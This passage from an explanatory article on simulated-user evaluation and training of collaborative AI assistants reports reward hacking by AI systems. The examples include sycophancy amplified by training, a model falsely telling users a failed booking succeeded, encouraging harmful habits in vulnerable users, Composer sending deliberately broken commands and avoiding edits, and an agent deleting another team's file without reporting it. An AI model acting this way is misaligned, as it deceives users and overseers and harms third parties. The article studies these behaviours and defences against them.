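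The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but in 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was usually the cause. A developer who studied only the failures with simulated customers would focus too much on the agent's execution and too little on helping people who leave something out or misunderstand.

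However, the participants in both studies were playing customers. Someone returning their own lamp knows which lamp it is, while a participant has to learn this from a task sheet and may misread it. Some failures that researchers blamed on customers may therefore come from role-playing, and the success rate with real customers could be higher than either study found. Researchers would need recordings of real customers with their own orders to find out.

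The choice of simulator can change which system looks better. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of three on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can sometimes act on a shared system too. With GPT-5.2 simulating the customer, the team did worse in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. When they reran the tied comparison with the benchmark's default customer, GPT-4.1, the team scored 10 points higher than the single agent.

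### A simulated analyst that tests the measures

A simulated user doesn't have to resemble a real person if the aim is to test a measure rather than an assistant. A shop can check its scales with a one-kilogram weight because it knows what they should show. In November 2026, Li and Nakahara did something similar in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, using a simulated data analyst whose habits they set themselves.

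The analyst and an AI agent look for the causes of faulty products in data from a semiconductor factory. The data has 272 usable sensor readings, and the task is to choose a few that separate faulty from good products and arrange them in a chart. The agent proposes a chart, and the analyst accepts, rejects or changes it. Three settings control the analyst: how many of the important sensors it knows, how readily it accepts proposals, and how much it explores on its own. A log records both partners' actions, and the measures use only this log and the answer key.

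Li and Nakahara then checked whether the measures reflected the settings. As they raised the analyst's readiness to accept proposals from 0 to 1, measured over-reliance rose from 0 to 1 and under-reliance fell from 1 to 0, as it should. But when the analyst knew more about the sensors, measured under-reliance hardly changed with the setting, which is a warning for anyone planning to use the measure with experts. A study of real analysts might not have revealed this problem, because nobody knows their true readiness to accept proposals.

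They also tested whether the agent remembers what the analyst teaches it. Over five sessions, the number of interventions the analyst needed to reach a set quality fell from 2.18 to 0.70. The data differed between sessions, so they checked whether later ones were just easier by running the same sessions without passing on the analyst's earlier judgements. The number then rose from 1.95 to 2.47, so the fall came from the agent's memory.

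The complementarity test compared the team with the analyst alone and the agent alone under 75 combinations of settings. The team beat both in 34.7% of combinations, all with an analyst who knew little. It never beat both when the agent made random proposals, which is some reassurance that the measure works. But the result depended heavily on the definition of a good chart. The quality score combines choosing the right sensors with making the chart readable and scaling it well. Raising the weight of readability and scaling from 0.40 to 0.60 increased the share of combinations in which the team beat both from 34.7% to 67%, probably because the agent is good at tidy layouts.

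Neither weight is wrong, but a developer could run the test first and then report the weight that makes the team look better. Choosing the weights before the test prevents this, and reporting results for several weights shows readers how much the results depend on that choice. Neither percentage estimates how often real teams would win, because the 75 combinations are evenly spaced settings and real analysts may cluster in a few of them.

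### Choosing a stand-in

| Stand-in | Conclusions it supports | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted partner with preset answers (PISA) | How test-takers differ when they face identical decisions | How they handle open conversation |
| Language model with a detailed script (RealCLI) | Whether an agent handles specific, planned situations | How often those situations arise and how users react |
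| Language model with a goal (τ-bench) | Large differences between agents, if they hold for several simulators | Success rates, satisfaction and differences between groups of users |
| Programmed user with known habits | Whether a measure responds to the behaviour it should detect | Whether the measure is useful with real users |

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people do a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This works when the differences are large. Suppose assistant A succeeds in 75% of simulated sessions and assistant B in 68%. If the true difference with people is also 7 points, a tester needs about 650 human sessions per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 sessions each, the difference would have to be about 18 points for the same chance of detection. Giving both assistants the same tasks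 reduces these numbers somewhat, but a small human check still can't confirm a close ranking. Testers should report such a ranking as a result for that simulator only.

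## Training systems to score well on collaboration

Developers can use the same score that ranks assistants to train them, which changes how the assistants behave. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A leaderboard has a similar but slower effect, because developers keep the versions that rank well.

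*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks an AI judge's score into three parts:

Score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge is biased when it favours something other than quality, such as length or a confident tone. This bias cancels out when a tester compares two assistants that benefit from it equally, but in training a model can raise its score by sounding more confident without doing better work.

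Optimizing harder for a score amplifies whatever the score already favours, good or bad. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows this for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The researchers drew N answers to each question from a model and kept the one that a reward model (a program trained to predict people's preferences) scored highest. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's bias more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction.

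### Four ways to raise a score

An assistant can score higher without collaborating better by:

- *pleasing the rater*, for example by agreeing or sounding certain;
- *exploiting the simulated user*, with wording that makes the program reveal more or complain less than a person would;
- *going through the motions*, by asking questions or sending updates that count towards the score but don't help the work;
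- *moving costs out of sight*, by leaving checks and corrections to someone whose time nobody records.

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on this score, with satisfaction rated from 1 to 5:

Score = 10 × success + 2 × satisfaction − turns

An employee of the housing association asks for the report on unpaid rent and wrongly says that former tenants' debts don't count. In some attempts, the assistant points out the accounting rule. The employee has to look it up, and rates the session 4 after 5 turns. In other attempts, the assistant agrees, delivers the report and declares it finished after 2 turns, and the employee rates the session 5. An AI judge that sees only the request and the report passes both kinds of attempt.

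| | Success | Satisfaction | Turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the rule | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 |
| Agrees and stops early | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 |

If the assistant agrees in two of eight attempts, the average score is 14.25. Agreeing scores 3.75 above that average and pointing out the rule scores 1.25 below it, so training makes agreement more common. Agreeing pleases the employee, but whoever finds the mistake later has to deal with it.

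A judge that could apply the accounting rules would fail the wrong report, which would score 8. If the judge catches the mistake with probability q, agreeing scores 18 − 10q on average, which is more than 13 whenever q is below one half. The judge therefore has to catch at least half of such mistakes for the success grade to offset the other two terms.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

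To offset the bias against clarifying questions described at the start, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded each response for how the rest of the conversation was likely to go. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a known goal and continued the conversation for a few turns after a candidate response. The response's reward was the average score of these simulated continuations:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

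The task score compares the result with a reference answer. The token count covers what the user reads and writes, and λ sets its weight. An AI judge rates qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote code that also deleted punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences. A judge rating only the immediate response scored the code higher. With two or three simulated turns added, the question earned a much higher reward because the user's answers led to a correct program.

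The reference answer is the best safeguard, since an assistant can't match it by agreeing with a mistaken user, but much real work has no reference answer. The length penalty is a weaker safeguard because it is capped at 1. If λ were 0.0005, conversations of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens would both lose one point.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The table compares one trained version with the original model, and with the original model when told to ask questions.

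| | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity rated by an AI judge | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity improved the most, but this is weak evidence of better collaboration because the training reward included an AI judge's rating of interactivity. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from about 10%.

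The study with real users is better evidence. It randomly assigned 201 people to one of the three assistants for help writing a document. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the original. They also spent 15.6% less time than with the version told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. Learning when to ask evidently helped more than a general instruction to ask.

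The participants rated the documents themselves, so the study can't show whether an independent reader would have found them better. Everyone also had to complete at least eight turns, so the assistants couldn't save time by finishing in fewer.

### Do the gains hold with people?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants in the same way except for the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. The researchers then had 283 people compare pairs of assistants side by side on writing tasks.

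| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with user trained on real messages | Wins against the original, with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

In an evaluation with the role-playing user, the two trained assistants would have scored equally well, each about 20 points above the original, but people saw no overall improvement in one of them. Using a larger model as the role-playing user didn't produce a better assistant, but simulating the user with a larger model trained on real messages did.

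CollabLLM also used a role-playing user, yet its gains carried over to people, possibly because its reward included a comparison with a reference answer. Suh and colleagues relied entirely on AI judges. The two studies also started from different models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

*CollabBench* (2026) trains agents in games where two partners share a task, such as finding household items and taking them to a table. The simulated partners have different personalities, including anxious and indecisive ones. The agent gets one reward for finishing the task efficiently and another at each step for how it treats its partner. In the household game, training a small model reduced the average number of steps from 85 to 72 in one role and from 90 to 64 in the other.

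Fifteen people then played with the original model, the fully trained one and one trained only for efficiency. Both trained models finished in significantly fewer steps than the original. The fully trained model received higher ratings for helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy, while participants described the efficiency-only model as efficient but cold. In the simulations, that model had gradually stopped communicating and played as though it were alone. The gains from simulation carried over to people, but the study was very small and covered only one game.

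Training with more difficult simulated users doesn't automatically help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with users who leave out information. In one comparison on τ²-bench, these agents' scores dropped less when the test user also left out information, but only because their scores with a cooperative user were lower to begin with. Other work hasn't been tested with people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports gains on a benchmark built from real requests, and *MIMESIS* (2026) cautions that a higher reward doesn't guarantee that users benefit.

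### Learning what users will approve of

In an early experiment on pleasing the rater, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model to get a thumbs-up from simulated users in four settings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

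In a setting resembling therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. The model learned to identify these users from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy showed little or no change.

Two countermeasures were only partly effective. Adding safety examples to training didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another model veto harmful conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the assistant then steered people away from booking, for instance by questioning a trip to New York in bad weather. Because the researchers designed the simulated users to be easy to manipulate, these experiments show what such training can produce but can't be used to estimate how often it happens in products.

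A milder version did reach the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company found that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

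Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The update changed several things at once, so this account can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

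*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, found that participants did not prefer models more sycophantic than the study's baseline model. This suggests a limit to what an assistant can gain by flattery, although the baseline may already have been as agreeable as people like.

Sycophancy can also benefit a company when nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised to a user who doesn't know how reliable it is. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best with an AI that sometimes tells the user what they already believe. This result is theoretical, but the checking habit is fairly common. For example, if an employee investigates only unexpected totals, an assistant that reports the expected total is less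 likely to be caught when that total is wrong.

### Gaming simulated users, judges and counts

*LOGIGEN* (2026) shows an agent adapting to the quirks of one simulated customer. During training, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0; a higher temperature makes a model's output more varied. Training reward rose faster and higher with the more predictable customer. But when the agent trained with that customer was tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score with DeepSeek stayed high, so a developer who tested only with DeepSeek would have missed the drop. The agent trained with the more varied customer eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

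AI judges can be exploited too. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained to continue conversations raised its score with needless clarifying questions, repeated confirmations and very long replies. A length-based reward meant to stop this led to new tricks. All of these tricks worked less well on a stronger judge that was not used in training.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique answers, with a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

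A model in a commercial product has also learned to imitate good collaboration for reward. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The number of edits would have kept falling if the developers hadn't noticed and changed the reward. Composer also learned to send deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers had been discarding examples with broken commands instead of counting them as failures.

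Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, it was 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it, leaving that team to deal with the loss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its own cheating figures as minimums because the AI monitor that counts cases may miss some. None of these rates directly measure how often models game collaboration scores, but a reward with loopholes is probably riskier with some models than with others.

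### What the defences cost

| Defence | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with people who took no part in training | Hundreds of participants | Pleasing the rater |
| Hidden and changing probes | New tests for every round | Moving costs out of sight |
| Measures that pull against each other | Extra measurement, and a choice of weights | Any trick that raises both |
| Delayed outcomes | Weeks of waiting | Errors that nobody finds, and their cost |
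| Audits of work outside the chat | Staff time and users' privacy | All four routes in sessions nobody audits |

Testing with real users can show that an assistant has adapted to a simulator, but users may like a sycophantic model, as OpenAI's trial users did. An average can also hide harm to a few people. Suh and colleagues used at least 90 participants for each pair of assistants. If 2% of users were vulnerable, as in the therapy experiment, a group of 90 would include about two of them, too few to noticeably change the average. Testing with a simulator not used in training is a cheaper first check, and it revealed the weakness of the assistants trained with role-playing users.

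The evidence best supports *changing probes*. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removed some of an AI judge's criteria at each training step, so a model couldn't rely on satisfying the same list every time. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, reducing gaming with little loss of reward on the training tasks. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found something similar when training simulated users to pass as real ones. A checker trained only once made the simulated users less natural, but repeatedly retraining the checker prevented this. Cheng and Reshidi's result suggests putting some probes where the assistant agrees with the user, since people are less likely to check there.

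*Opposing measures* work only if gaming one lowers the other. In the rent example, agreeing improves both satisfaction and turn count, so neither measure limits gaming of the other. Composer's number of edits was a better measure to pair with its number of questions, because the number of edits fell when Composer avoided work. *InfoPO* (2026) separates questions about a specific missing item, such as an order number, from generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?" Counting only the specific questions would make it harder to pad the count, but an assistant could still ask for an order number it didn't need.

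*CollabBench* adds a reward for sending messages to an AI judge's rating. A message earns 1 point, and the judge adds between 0 and 1, so a useless message earns at least as much of this combined reward as the most helpful silent action. The separate reward for finishing the task discourages constant messaging. Multiplying the message reward by the judge's rating would fix the problem, provided the judge can recognize a useless message. *CollabBench* acknowledges that preventing such gaming remains an open problem.

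*Delayed outcomes* include whether the work was kept. In Cursor's comparison, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% with the improved model, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures are more convincing than ratings because users had work to finish. But code can also stay in place because nobody reads it. Delayed outcomes also don't suit fast training. If the finance officer takes 30 days to find a mistake in a rent report, a developer who releases a version every five hours will have released 144 versions by then.

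*Auditors* can follow a document to the finance officer and measure the time spent correcting it, but audits are too expensive to cover more than a small share of sessions, which makes them hard to use as a training reward. In the rent example, agreeing earns 5 points more than pointing out the rule. If auditors check 5% of sessions and always find the mistake, the penalty must exceed 5 / 0.05, or 100 points, to remove the incentive. Such a rare and heavy penalty could make training unstable. It makes more sense to keep audit results out of training and use them to decide whether to release a version. Even then, a developer who audits 20 versions and releases the best one has started optimizing for the audit.

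### Is a flawed process score better than none?

Training on task success alone would reward the first two housing sessions equally, even though they took different amounts of effort. An assistant can still game the reward by exploiting whatever decides success. This training can also make an assistant less pleasant to work with, as CollabBench's efficiency-only agent was.

Training on a flawed signal can also be useful up to a point. The agent in *LOGIGEN* improved with both customers before it began to decline with the one it hadn't trained with. A developer who tracks an independent measure can stop training when such a decline begins. Cursor's users benefited from an imperfect reward partly because the developers monitored Composer's behaviour and fixed the loopholes it found.

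Halving the weights of the process terms, satisfaction and turns, in the rent example reduces the advantage of agreeing from 5 points to 2.5, so the success grade has to catch only a quarter of the mistakes instead of half. Removing both terms would eliminate the advantage, but the assistant would have no incentive to spare the employee a pointless turn. The better the success grade detects mistakes the user hasn't noticed, the more weight a developer can safely give to the process terms.
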